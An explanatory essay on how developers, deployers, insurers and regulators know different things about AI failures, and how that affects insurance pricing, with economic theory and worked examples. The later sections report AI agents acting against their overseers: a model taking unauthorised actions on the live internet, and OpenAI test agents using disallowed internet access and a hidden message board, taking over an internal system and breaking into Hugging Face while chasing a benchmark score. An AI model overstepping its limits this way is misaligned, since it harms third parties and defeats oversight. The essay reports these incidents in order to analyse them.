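# What AI developers know that buyers, regulators and insurers do not, and how it affects the pricing of AI risk

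## Who knows what about an AI product, and how is its risk priced?

Most businesses that use artificial intelligence rent a model from one of a few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and fit it into their own work or products. A model is a program trained on very large amounts of text and other data. A company that trains a model and supplies it to others is a developer, and a business that buys access and uses the model is a deployer. When the product fails and somebody loses money, the failure also involves the customer who suffered the loss, the insurer who may have to pay for it, and the public authority that oversees the trade.

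An AI product's developer, buyers, regulators and insurers know very different things about how likely it is to fail. Economists call this an information asymmetry, which means that one party to a deal knows more than the other about something that affects the deal's value or risk. A common argument is that information asymmetries lead people to misprice AI risk, which slows the adoption of AI and reduces public trust in it. To test this argument, we need to be clear about what each party knows and what a price for risk is.

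### A customer-service agent, from developer to insurer

Suppose a furniture retailer puts a customer-service agent on its website. The retailer rents a model, writes instructions for it, connects it to the order system and the returns policy, and lets it answer questions and approve small refunds. It is an agent because it can act as well as answer questions. The policy allows returns within 30 days, but the agent tells a customer that the limit is 90 days.

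*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a passenger who had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The airline's own web page said they could not apply after travelling. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told people. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. The case is good evidence on who pays for a chatbot's wrong answer, but it doesn't show how rented models fail, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of system the chatbot was.

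The developer of the retailer's model knows most about the model itself. It tested the model before release and may know, for instance, how often the model makes up an answer when the documents it is given contain none. After release, it can also observe use across many deployers, within limits it sets by contract. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement allows the company to use customers' content only to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse, unless the customer agrees to more. But the developer has no particular reason to know the retailer's returns policy, so it usually won't know that "90 days" is wrong.

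The retailer does know that, if its staff read the logs. It has its own instructions to the model, the record of each conversation, and the complaints. It does not have any test results the developer has not published, and it does not hear about similar failures at other firms. Under the same agreement, a customer can ask OpenAI once a year for an independent auditor's reports, but these cover security controls, which have little to do with whether a model invents a returns policy.

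The customer sees only one reply, on the company's own site. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) points out that an invented policy looks real when it comes through an official support channel. The tribunal likewise saw no reason why a passenger should know which part of an airline's website to believe.

The insurer has the retailer's application form and, later, its claims. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the London market, surveyed 144 market participants and concluded that insurers are "remote to insureds' use of AI" and often cannot tell whether a client uses it. The quotation appears in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The association also observed that insurers collect little data on AI use when they write a policy, so they lack some of this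 information because they don't ask for it. The insurer also cannot easily check whether the retailer takes less care once it has cover, a tendency known as moral hazard.

Finally, a regulator has complaints, court rulings and whatever the law requires companies to report. It would probably not learn of a wrong answer about sofas until many customers had complained.

The developer knows things about the model that the retailer does not, and the retailer knows things about its own use of the model that neither the developer nor the insurer knows. Writers on insurance mostly consider the retailer's private knowledge, but an insurer that persuaded the retailer to disclose everything would still lack the developer's test results.

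Much of what the better-informed parties know consists of early warning signals, which are test results, near misses, alerts or usage patterns that point to a possible harm before it occurs or becomes public. Examples would be a pre-release test in which the model invents store policies, or a cluster of odd refunds in the retailer's logs. Air Canada told the passenger on 8 February 2023 that it had noted the chatbot's fault. This was three days after the passenger emailed a screenshot and almost three months after the conversation. The decision does not record whether other passengers had received the same answer in between. That would be the important fact for an insurer, because a fault that costs C$812 once can cost much more if the chatbot repeats it to everyone who asks.

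### Where the risk gets a price

Risk pricing means turning an estimate of possible losses into a premium, a contract term or a discount. The most visible case is the insurance premium, which consists of the expected loss and a loading. The expected loss is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. The loading is what the insurer adds for expenses, capital, profit and uncertainty.

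Suppose, with invented figures, that the retailer's insurer sees a 10% chance each year of a dispute costing $20,000, and a 1% chance of a claim by many customers together costing $1 million. The expected loss is

0.10 × $20,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $12,000.

Adding a 50% loading to the expected loss of $12,000 gives a premium of $18,000. Five-sixths of the expected loss comes from the rare large claim, whose probability is the figure the insurer has least basis for estimating. If facts known only to the developer and the retailer showed that this probability was 3%, the expected loss would be $32,000, and the insurer would be charging far less than it should expect to pay in claims. If they showed it was 0.2%, the expected loss would be $4,000 and the retailer would be overpaying.

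Developers and deployers also price risk through their contract, although the invoice does not list it separately. A liability cap limits what the developer owes the deployer, and an indemnity is a promise to pay certain claims that outsiders bring. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the OpenAI agreement both set the general cap at the customer's last twelve months of fees, and both offer an indemnity for intellectual-property claims. A retailer that pays $40,000 a year for the model and then faces the $1 million claim could ordinarily recover $40,000 at most. It might recover nothing, since both companies make the customer responsible for checking the model's answers. In principle, the retailer should pay less for a model on those terms than for one with a fuller guarantee. But a cap tied to fees reflects risk only crudely, because it rises with how much a customer uses the model,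 whatever the use. A firm whose agent promises refunds has the same protection as a firm with an equal bill whose agent writes product descriptions.

The retailer benefits from deploying the agent if the expected benefit exceeds the combined cost of the fee, the insurance premium, human checks and uninsured losses. A buyer who cannot tell a reliable model from an unreliable one may demand a discount on either, limit the agent to low-risk questions, or have staff approve every refund.

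Willingness to pay for insurance roughly indicates how seriously buyers take the risk. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a report for the Geneva Association, an insurers' association, draws on a survey of 600 people involved in corporate insurance decisions in the six largest insurance markets. More than 90% saw a need for cover against the risks of generative AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. The survey did not offer them a policy at a stated price, so their answers may overstate what they would actually pay. Demand was higher among firms with high exposure or severe past failures. Jia and colleagues read this as a possible sign of adverse selection, the tendency of the riskiest customers to buy the most insurance when the insurer cannot tell them from the rest.

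A regulator's estimate of risk affects a deployer's costs through the rules it sets. From 1 January 2027, businesses in California must try to connect a customer using a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). A retailer must therefore pay staff to be available. This duty is the same however careful the deployer is, whereas a well-informed insurer could charge a lower premium to a firm whose agent seldom errs.

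The European Union's AI Act likewise sets heavier duties for uses that lawmakers have classed as high-risk. CSIS notes that an amending law in July 2026 postponed those duties to December 2027 for stand-alone systems. The delay changed the cost of deploying such a system without changing how dangerous it was.

### Too cheap, too dear or not for sale

Mispricing is a price for risk that departs, in either direction, from what the risk would cost if the available facts were shared. Which direction it takes depends a good deal on how the insurance policy treats AI:

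- Silent cover is insurance that may pay for AI losses because the policy neither mentions nor excludes them.
- An exclusion is policy wording that removes AI-related losses from cover.
- Affirmative cover is insurance that names AI losses and promises to pay for them.

Insurers are most likely to underprice AI risk in silent cover. Many existing cyber and general liability policies cover many AI risks, as Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, explains in Tufts Now. If the retailer bought its liability policy before it had an agent, its risk changed when the agent went live but its premium did not. In a July 2026 report, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in conventional policies like these. Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports both the estimate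 and critics' point that AIUC, which sells specialist AI insurance, stands to gain if insurers believe it. It is still plausible that these policies hold a large share of the exposure, because few older policies mention AI, but the exact figure is less certain.

Insurance for AI risk becomes too expensive when insurers cannot tell good products from bad and charge everyone for the uncertainty. Ed Pocock of Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, said in Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced." He expects that insurers without access to a model might add a charge for uncertainty to their premiums, which would raise costs for all. The main example was Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had released only to vetted partners. Outsiders can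 test the ordinary commercial model behind a retailer's agent, but *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods* (Mixides, 2026) reports that the broker found problems even there, because existing tests tend to measure performance more than how a system behaves in real conditions.

An insurer may also decline to price a risk, usually by excluding it from the policy. This is mispricing only if the facts, once shared, would have supported a premium that some buyer would accept. Otherwise, the insurer has correctly judged that the risk is a bad one to insure.

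The retailer could easily meet all three treatments at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions and concluded that the market is sorting AI risk by type of harm. Some insurers advertise cover for false answers, some for models that become less accurate over time, and some for deepfake fraud. The comparison relies on insurers' public materials, and a contract may not pay for false answers even if the product page names them, so the paper treats its count of affirmative cover as an upper bound.

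### Withheld knowledge, shared uncertainty and correlated loss

A high premium or a refused policy does not by itself show that anyone kept anything back. Three different causes can produce it.

Withheld knowledge is information asymmetry in the strict sense, where one party knows a fact that the party setting the price does not. Examples are the developer's unpublished test result and the retailer's use of an agent that it did not mention on the application form. Withholding a fact need not involve bad faith, because the party that knows it may have a duty of confidentiality, or the application form may not include the right question.

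Uncertainty is shared when nobody, including the developer, knows a fact about the product, either because the fact does not exist yet or because nobody can find it out. Jia and colleagues describe flaws in generative models that even the developers cannot trace or audit. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* discusses an agent that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta. It was difficult to reconstruct what the agent had done and why, because the records were sparse and such agents do not behave the same way each time.

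People disagree about how long this uncertainty must last. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, considers the usual complaint about missing loss data a distraction, because every new risk lacks a loss history and testers can stress a live AI system far more cheaply than a nuclear plant. Trout, who works for AIUC, worries more that AI is changing so quickly that past losses may be a poor guide to future ones. Outsiders can hardly tell whether a developer doesn't know about a risk or isn't disclosing what it knows.

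Correlated losses strike many insured firms at once, for example because they all use the same model. They would remain a problem even if everybody knew everything. An insurer that covers 1,000 retailers, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim, can expect to pay an average of $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, it pays close to that in most years and more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If the only danger is a faulty update to a model that all 1,000 retailers rent, it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The expected loss per policy is $10,000 in both cases, but in the second the insurer needs access to a billion dollars of capital and must charge for it. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, whom CSIS quotes, describes the fear as one provider's mistake that turns into "1,000 or 10,000 losses". Leung and colleagues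 regard this dependence on a few models as the only truly new problem that AI poses for insurers.

If the developer and the retailer disclosed everything they know, the part of the price that came from withheld knowledge would change, quite possibly upwards. The loading for shared uncertainty would stay until somebody learned something new, and most of the capital charge for correlated loss would stay as well. CSIS calls information asymmetry the most fundamental obstacle to insuring AI and expects all the others to become easier to fix once it is gone. That is plausible for shared uncertainty, since everyone would learn something from pooled records, but less convincing for correlated loss. An insurer that knew which model each client rented could count its exposure and perhaps turn some clients away, but the remaining clients would still fail together, and CSIS itself proposes a government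 backstop for losses on that scale.

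## What does economic theory predict when one side knows more?

Most of the theory of withheld knowledge comes from a few papers on used cars and insurance. They show that a market can shrink or disappear even when every customer would gain from trading. In these models, the harm comes from one side knowing more than the other. Ignorance that both sides share does much less harm, although surveys of insurers suggest it raises premiums substantially in practice.

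### Quality that buyers cannot see

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses the example of used cars. An owner learns over time whether a car is good or a "lemon", but a buyer cannot tell. Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price, which reflects their average quality. That price is too low for the owners of the best cars, who keep them. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, buyers offer less, and more owners decide not to sell.

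A numerical version of the model shows how far this can go. The quality of cars, x, ranges evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every car would be worth more to a buyer than to its owner. At a price p, only owners whose cars have a quality below p will sell, and the average quality on offer is p/2. To a buyer, such a car is worth

1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p,

which is less than the price. This is true at any price, so nobody buys a car.

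Suppose instead that the owners know no more than the buyers. Everyone treats each car as having the average quality of 1. Owners will sell for anything above 1 and buyers will pay up to 1.5, so the cars sell. Buyers know as little about each car as before, but owners can no longer tell which cars are good and hold them back.

In insurance, the seller is usually the party that knows less. Akerlof used his model to explain why Americans over 65 had so much trouble buying medical insurance, even though insurers could in principle have charged them more. As the premium rises, the people still willing to pay it are increasingly those who are sure they will need the insurance, an effect called adverse selection. The insurer's costs therefore rise with the premium, and there may be no premium at which it breaks even.

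### A hundred AI vendors

Suppose 100 vendors sell AI products to other businesses and want insurance against the claims their products may cause. Half have an expected loss of $20,000 a year and half $100,000. Each vendor knows which kind it is from its own tests and logs, but the insurer does not. If we ignore the markup for expenses and profit, the insurer charges everyone the average expected loss, $60,000 a year.

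A safe vendor will pay at most $30,000, one and a half times its expected loss, so all 50 safe vendors leave. The insurer now collects 50 × $60,000 = $3 million from the risky vendors and should expect to pay out 50 × $100,000 = $5 million, so it has to raise the premium to $100,000. The risky vendors stay if they too will pay up to one and a half times their expected loss, or $150,000 each.

The risky vendors end up paying what their cover costs the insurer, so the loss falls on the safe vendors. Each safe vendor would have paid up to $30,000 for cover that costs the insurer $20,000, so the 50 of them together forgo a benefit of 50 × $10,000 = $500,000 a year. Anyone who looked only at the $100,000 premium would also overestimate how dangerous the vendors' products are.

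The severity of this problem depends on the share of vendors that are risky. If 88 of the 100 vendors were safe, the average expected loss would be $29,600 and the safe vendors would keep buying insurance. They would pay too much for their level of risk and the 12 risky vendors would pay too little, but all 100 would be insured.

Now suppose an independent laboratory offers a $2,000 test that every safe vendor passes and every risky vendor fails. The insurer charges vendors that pass $20,000 and all others $100,000. A safe vendor pays $22,000 for the test and the cover, $8,000 less than the cover is worth to it, so it buys cover again. The risky vendors pay the same as before, since they had already lost their subsidy when the safe vendors stopped buying cover.

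The test still works if it makes only a few mistakes. If 5 of the 50 risky vendors pass, the 55 vendors that pass have an average expected loss of about $27,300. With the fee, a safe vendor pays $29,300, which is just low enough for it to stay. If 10 risky vendors pass, the average rises to $33,300 and the safe vendors leave again. If risky vendors could retake the test and show the insurer only a pass, the test would soon become useless.

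### Menus that make customers sort themselves

An insurer can also separate the two groups without a test. *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) models a market in which insurers choose both the amount of cover and its price. Customers differ only in their probability of an accident, which they know and the insurers do not. Each customer buys one policy, and any insurer may enter the market.

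In this model, a single policy for both groups cannot last. If everybody buys the same policy at the average price, a rival can offer slightly less cover for a lower premium. Low-risk customers are more willing to accept that trade because they expect to claim less often. They switch to the rival, and the original policy starts to lose money. Only a pair of policies can last. High-risk customers buy full cover at a high price, and low-risk customers buy partial cover at a low price. The partial cover must be small enough that high-risk customers don't want it.

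The 100 vendors illustrate this if each values cover at one and a half times the losses it removes. A policy that pays 35% of every loss costs the insurer $7,000 a year for a safe vendor, which values it at $10,500. A risky vendor would value the same policy at $52,500 and gain $45,500 by buying it for $7,000, but it prefers full cover at $100,000, from which it gains $50,000. If the cheaper policy paid 40% of losses for $8,000, the risky vendor would gain $52,000 from it and switch. Safe vendors therefore can't insure much more than a third of their losses.

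So in theory, careful firms may find limited cover rather than none. Rothschild and Stiglitz note that high-risk customers make low-risk ones worse off without benefiting themselves. If the high-risk customers disclosed their risk, the low-risk ones could get full cover and nobody would be worse off.

The 1976 model has well-known gaps. When high-risk customers are few, a shared policy can attract everyone away from the two separate policies. A rival can then lure the low-risk customers out of the shared policy, so the market never settles. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko later showed that it does settle if insurers and customers can choose what to disclose. In their model both groups share a policy, and high-risk customers add a second one that they don't disclose. Azevedo and Gottlieb (2017) point out that the 1976 model lets customers differ in only one respect. AI vendors surely differ in several,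 such as how often their products fail and how much a failure costs. The 1976 model also applies only to risks that an insurer can spread over many customers. It excludes floods, plagues and nuclear war, and a fault in an AI model that many vendors rent would probably belong on that list.

### Why an insurer might refuse a whole group

Insurers sometimes turn away a whole class of customers without quoting a price. This is puzzling because earlier models, in which insurers could offer any combination of price and cover, implied that some trade would always take place. Hendren (2013), in *Private Information and Insurance Rejections*, argues that insurers reject these customers because the customers know things about their own risk that insurers do not.

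Consider people who look alike to an insurer, for example because they have all had a stroke. Each of them has a privately known probability p of needing the insurance. Any policy that attracts a person with probability p also attracts everyone in the group whose probability is higher, so the insurer must charge enough to cover them all. If nobody in the group is willing to pay that much, there is no trade. To write this as a formula, let m be the number of times more that an extra dollar is worth to these people after a loss than without one, and let A be the average probability among everyone at least as risky as p. There is no trade when, for every p in the group below 1,

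m × p/(1 − p) ≤ A/(1 − A).

The left side is what a person with probability p of a loss would pay for a small amount of cover, and the right side is what that cover costs the insurer when everyone at higher risk buys it too. If probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, an insurer can sell cover only if people will pay more than double the fair price.

Hendren tested this on long-term care, disability and life insurance in the United States, using a survey that asked people to estimate the chance, from 0 to 100%, of events such as entering a nursing home, and then recorded what happened. Among people insurers would reject, these estimates predicted the event even after accounting for everything an insurer could observe. Hendren found no clear sign of private knowledge among people insurers would accept. For a market to exist, the rejected group would have had to accept a markup equivalent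 to a tax of 82% on long-term care insurance, 66% on disability insurance and 42% on life insurance.

The proposed explanation is that there is one way to be healthy and many hidden ways to be sick. Something similar may be true of AI products, so an insurer that excludes all AI losses could be reacting to vendors' private knowledge. The insurer may also fear that thousands of claims will arrive together, a risk this model leaves out.

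### Why silence does not give a firm away

In theory, all safe vendors should publish their test results, and an insurer could then identify the risky vendors by their silence. Grossman made this argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom published a similar one the same year.

Grossman's example is a seller of boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. If the label promises at least six apples, a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and got a better price. By the same reasoning, a box without a label must be empty. The seller can work this out too, and so puts the true number on every box. The argument needs five premises:

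- The seller knows the quality of the product.
- Buyers know that the seller knows it.
- The seller cannot get away with a lie, because buyers can check the claim afterwards for nothing.
- Disclosure is free.
- Buyers assume the worst about whatever the seller leaves out, and the seller expects them to.

The first two premises fail if some firms have nothing to report, as Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985. Suppose only half of the safe vendors and half of the risky ones have tested their products, and the rest don't know which kind they are. The 25 safe vendors with results publish them, which leaves 75 silent vendors, of whom 25 are hiding bad results and 50 have no results. The average expected loss of the silent group is about $73,300, so a risky vendor saves nearly $27,000 a year by keeping quiet. This saving shrinks as testing becomes more common. If 80% of each kind had tested their products,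 the silent group's average would be about $86,700 and a risky vendor would save only half as much.

Disclosure can also be difficult, risky or expensive. Grossman sets these problems aside in the main argument but gives the example of a doctor who would need to teach a patient four years of medicine to explain some research on ulcers. An underwriter might have similar trouble understanding a developer's full test results. Publishing them could also help attackers and competitors, or give a claimant evidence that the firm knew about a fault. In the example above, a safe vendor gains at most $10,000 a year by proving that it is safe. If proof costs more than that, the vendor will say nothing, and the insurer would be wrong to treat its silence as a sign of bad results.

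The last premise depends partly on psychology. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested it in a simple game where a sender had private information and chose whether to disclose it to a receiver. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told, at least without repeated feedback. Senders guessed this correctly on average, and how much they withheld depended on what they expected receivers to do. Underwriters are professionals and may be harder to fool than the players in an experiment, but an insurer that has paid few AI claims has also had little feedback.

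Grossman argues that a warranty can take the place of disclosure when nobody can check quality directly. A seller who won't offer a full warranty presumably expects breakdowns. By that reasoning, the liability caps in OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms would be a bad sign about their models. But Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the seller's quality. A deployer's instructions and checks also affect how often an AI product fails, and deployers would have less reason to take care with them if the developer paid for every failure.

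### Less care after the policy starts

That last problem is moral hazard, which is about what firms do once they have cover, while adverse selection is about which firms buy it.

Suppose a vendor spends $15,000 a year on staff who check its product's answers, which reduces its expected loss from $50,000 to $20,000. Without insurance, the checks save the vendor $30,000, more than they cost. If it has full cover for a fixed premium of $20,000, the checks save it nothing, so it stops them and the insurer's expected payout rises to $50,000. An insurer that foresees this will charge $50,000 from the start, even to a vendor that would have liked to promise to keep checking.

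If the insurer can't observe the checks, it can leave part of each loss with the vendor. The checks cost $15,000 and reduce expected losses by $30,000, so they remain worthwhile to the vendor as long as it bears more than half of each loss. This works only if the vendor doesn't insure its share elsewhere. Arnott and Stiglitz, in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets with Moral Hazard*, consider how insurers can limit a customer's total cover indirectly. For example, all insurers could sell only policies large enough that customers choose to buy from a single company.

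Insurers can also reward care they can observe. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) suggest basing premiums on safety standards and certification, much as car insurers give discounts for safe driving. This requires someone to verify what the firm does. Eling, Jia and Wang write in *Insights* that insurers struggle to verify firms' controls on generative AI, so they can expect both adverse selection and moral hazard.

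Partial cover makes sense against both of these problems, so a low limit on an AI policy is weak evidence that the insurer had either one in mind.

### Doubts that everybody shares

If none of the 100 vendors knew whether it was safe, each would expect to lose $60,000. Each would pay up to $90,000 for cover, so all of them would buy it at $60,000. The insurers in Rothschild and Stiglitz's model care only about their average profit, so they wouldn't charge extra for uncertainty about the probability of a loss, though real insurers do seem to.

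Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, report surveys of actuaries, who estimate the cost of risks, underwriters, who decide whether to insure them and at what price, and reinsurers, who insure other insurers. They call a probability ambiguous when there is a best estimate but experts disagree widely about it. Underwriters priced cover for a loss of $1 million with a probability of 1%, or an expected loss of $10,000. The instructions told them to leave out expenses and profit. In some versions the probability was ambiguous. In others the loss was uncertain, with a best estimate of $1 million and a possible range from nothing to $2 million. Their average answers imply these premiums:

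| Risk | Both known | Ambiguous probability | Uncertain loss | Both unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed risk | $15,900 | $24,400 | $17,900 | $27,000 |
| Earthquake damage to a factory | $19,600 | $23,300 | $23,800 | $29,400 |
| Leak from an underground chemical tank | $17,500 | $27,000 | $24,400 | $32,300 |

For the chemical tank, ambiguity about the probability raised the premium by 54%, although the best estimate was the same. The underwriters also charged well over $10,000 when nothing was ambiguous, so the differences between columns are more informative than the premiums themselves.

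The actuaries priced a warranty on 100,000 computer components. Each component had a 1% chance of failing and would cost $100 to repair, so the fair price was $1 per component. When components failed independently, the median price was $1.05 with a known probability and $2 with an ambiguous one. When either all of them failed or none did, the median price was $1.22 with a known probability and $11.11 with an ambiguous one.

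The last figure is hard to explain with standard theory. If the components fail together, the insurer is making one large bet, and only the average probability should matter. Yet ambiguity made the price about nine times as high. Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992), in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, likewise conclude that actuaries' prices for perfectly correlated risks do not fit expected utility theory, the usual model of rational choice under risk. The actuaries' notes suggest they used rules of thumb. One multiplied a $100,000 loss by a probability of 35% to get $35,000, then added 25% as a "conf factor" in the version where the probability was ambiguous.

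These surveys used hypothetical policies, and only 14 to 22 actuaries priced each version of the warranty. The response rates were 40% for actuaries, 19% for underwriters and 9% for reinsurers. The surveys are therefore a poor guide to the exact size of the effect for AI. The direction of the effect is more reliable because it was the same in all three groups.

A later experiment found a smaller effect. In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (2011), Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues asked American insurers to price cover against floods, hurricanes and house fires. The insurers charged 25% to 30% more for a one-year policy when the probability was ambiguous than when it was known. Even this may overstate their dislike of ambiguity. The known probability was 1% and the ambiguous one lay between 0.5% and 2%, so an insurer who simply used the average of those two figures,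 1.25%, would also have charged 25% more. The experiment is more useful for showing how the form of ambiguity affects prices. When two advisers gave conflicting estimates, insurers charged 8.5% more for floods and 13.9% more for hurricanes, but 8.3% less for house fires, than when both advisers gave the same vague range.

### How to tell withheld knowledge from shared uncertainty

Either cause can make AI insurance expensive, so we can't tell from the premium alone which one is responsible. Refusals may be a little more informative. Kunreuther and colleagues interviewed reinsurers and found that they tended to decline a risk at any price if they thought "there is something you don't know that could make a difference". The reinsurers would probably insure a risk that was unfamiliar or that experts disagreed about, but might charge more. These results are preliminary and show what reinsurers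 suspect, which may differ from what their customers know.

The usual statistical test for whether customers know more about their risk than insurers do is whether those who buy more cover also make more claims. Uncertainty shared by both sides should not produce this pattern on its own, because a firm that doesn't know it is risky has no special reason to buy more insurance. But moral hazard also produces the pattern, and the test leaves out everyone insurers have turned away.

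An insurer's reaction to new disclosures would also be useful evidence. If a developer showed underwriters its test records and they then raised or lowered its customers' premiums, the developer had probably known something that mattered to the price. If premiums stayed the same, the records may have contained nothing new, or the underwriters may not have known how to interpret them.

The most direct evidence would come from applying Hendren's method to AI. Before the policy year began, researchers would ask vendors to estimate their own chance of a loss and record everything the insurer knew about them. Developers could give the researchers their unpublished test results at the same time. The insurer must not see the estimates or the test results, or vendors would have a reason to estimate low. If either predicted losses better than the insurer's information did, vendors or developers had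 known something useful that the insurer did not. Sloan, Robinson and Eldred, in *Does Private Information Influence Automobile Insurance Purchase Decisions?*, found this kind of knowledge among drivers. Those who thought an accident more likely did have more accidents, and they also bought insurance that left them less exposed. If AI vendors' estimates and developers' results predicted nothing extra, shared uncertainty would be the better explanation, provided there were enough losses to show a pattern.

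## What do developers learn before anyone else does?

A developer's unpublished records can help an insurer price risk more accurately only if they contain warnings of later losses. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their own accidents, which show that such records sometimes do. Both companies had warnings for weeks or months before outsiders heard of them, but for much of that time nobody with the power to act on the warnings understood what they meant.

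### Five kinds of early warning signal

Developers have test results on models they have not released and may never release. Customers normally learn about a model's tests from its system card, the document on tests, limits and risks that the developer publishes with the model. A model that stays inside the company may never get one. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, got an earlier look for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it use their most capable internal models, and shared the models' unedited written reasoning and private information about how they monitored the models. Buyers and insurers had to wait for the published report.

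Tests also produce near misses, in which a model does something that could have harmed somebody but did not. Usually only the developer and any outside firm helping to run the test can see these when they happen. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents, across all the major developers, in which agents clearly acted against the intentions of the people in charge of them. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst, so even the developers may not have a complete list.

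Monitoring alerts go to the developer's staff, and outsiders hear of them only if the company later publishes an account. Sometimes an outside tester sees the problem first. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a case that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August 2026. During the institute's tests, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet.

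Developers also collect data on how customers use and misuse their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes fraud, cyberattacks and other operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", but everyone else may have waited up to nine months to read about the earliest cases. An insurer that covers fraud would want to know about new methods sooner.

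Finally, a developer's employees may have unpublished worries, which outsiders learn of if somebody resigns in public or talks to a journalist. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an article on the news site Axios based on more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. An insurer could not do much with this, because the article does not give the number of worried employees, and neither the employees nor the companies identified the test results behind their statements.

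### What OpenAI and Hugging Face knew, and when

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to score well on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. A prototype that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the break-in, so keeping it off the market did not protect Hugging Face. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August is the main source for who knew what.

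| Date in 2026 | Inside OpenAI | Outside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and some internet access that the tests did not allow. | Nobody knows. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to an ExploitGym run and the message board. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop. | Nobody knows. |
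| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that an internal system has been taken over. The leaders handling the incident do not know about the message board. | A day later, OpenAI tells the system's supplier about a flaw in its software. |
| 11–13 July | Nobody notices the intrusion. | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | OpenAI learns of the intrusion, but not of its own part in it. | Hugging Face announces that it has detected and stopped an intrusion. |
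| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, to ask whether its own data is affected. | Hugging Face does not know whose agents were responsible. |
| 19 July | A new alert leads responders to the tests. They see no link to Hugging Face yet. | No change. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence of the link and contacts Hugging Face. | Hugging Face learns that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible. |
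| 21 July | OpenAI makes its first public statement. | The public learns whose models they were. |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes the intruder as an autonomous AI agent system but leaves open which model powered it. Hugging Face and OpenAI settled this by comparing the evidence each held. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

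Other outsiders knew much less. UpGuard's *Hugging Face data breach* (2026), a web page from a company that assesses other firms' cybersecurity, listed the source of the breach as unknown. It also said Hugging Face reported the breach on 20 July, four days after the actual date. An insurer that relied on such public summaries would have had no reason to connect the breach to OpenAI.

OpenAI's public statement on 21 July left out what staff had seen in May and June and the incident of 5 July. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which fairly describes the alert on 19 July. Its updates a week later did not mention the earlier signs either. OpenAI called its findings preliminary, and it may not yet have connected them with those signs. Executives at other AI companies were by then demanding more details, according to Fortune (2026).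 On 29 July, Forlini (2026) noted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that outsiders still did not know when OpenAI had realised that its models were responsible. OpenAI published the account of the missed signs on 26 August, three months after its staff saw the first of them.

### Did OpenAI know?

Much of the press coverage treated the missed signs as proof that OpenAI had known. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI conceded only that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, which might or might not have prevented the breach. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, overstated that concession.

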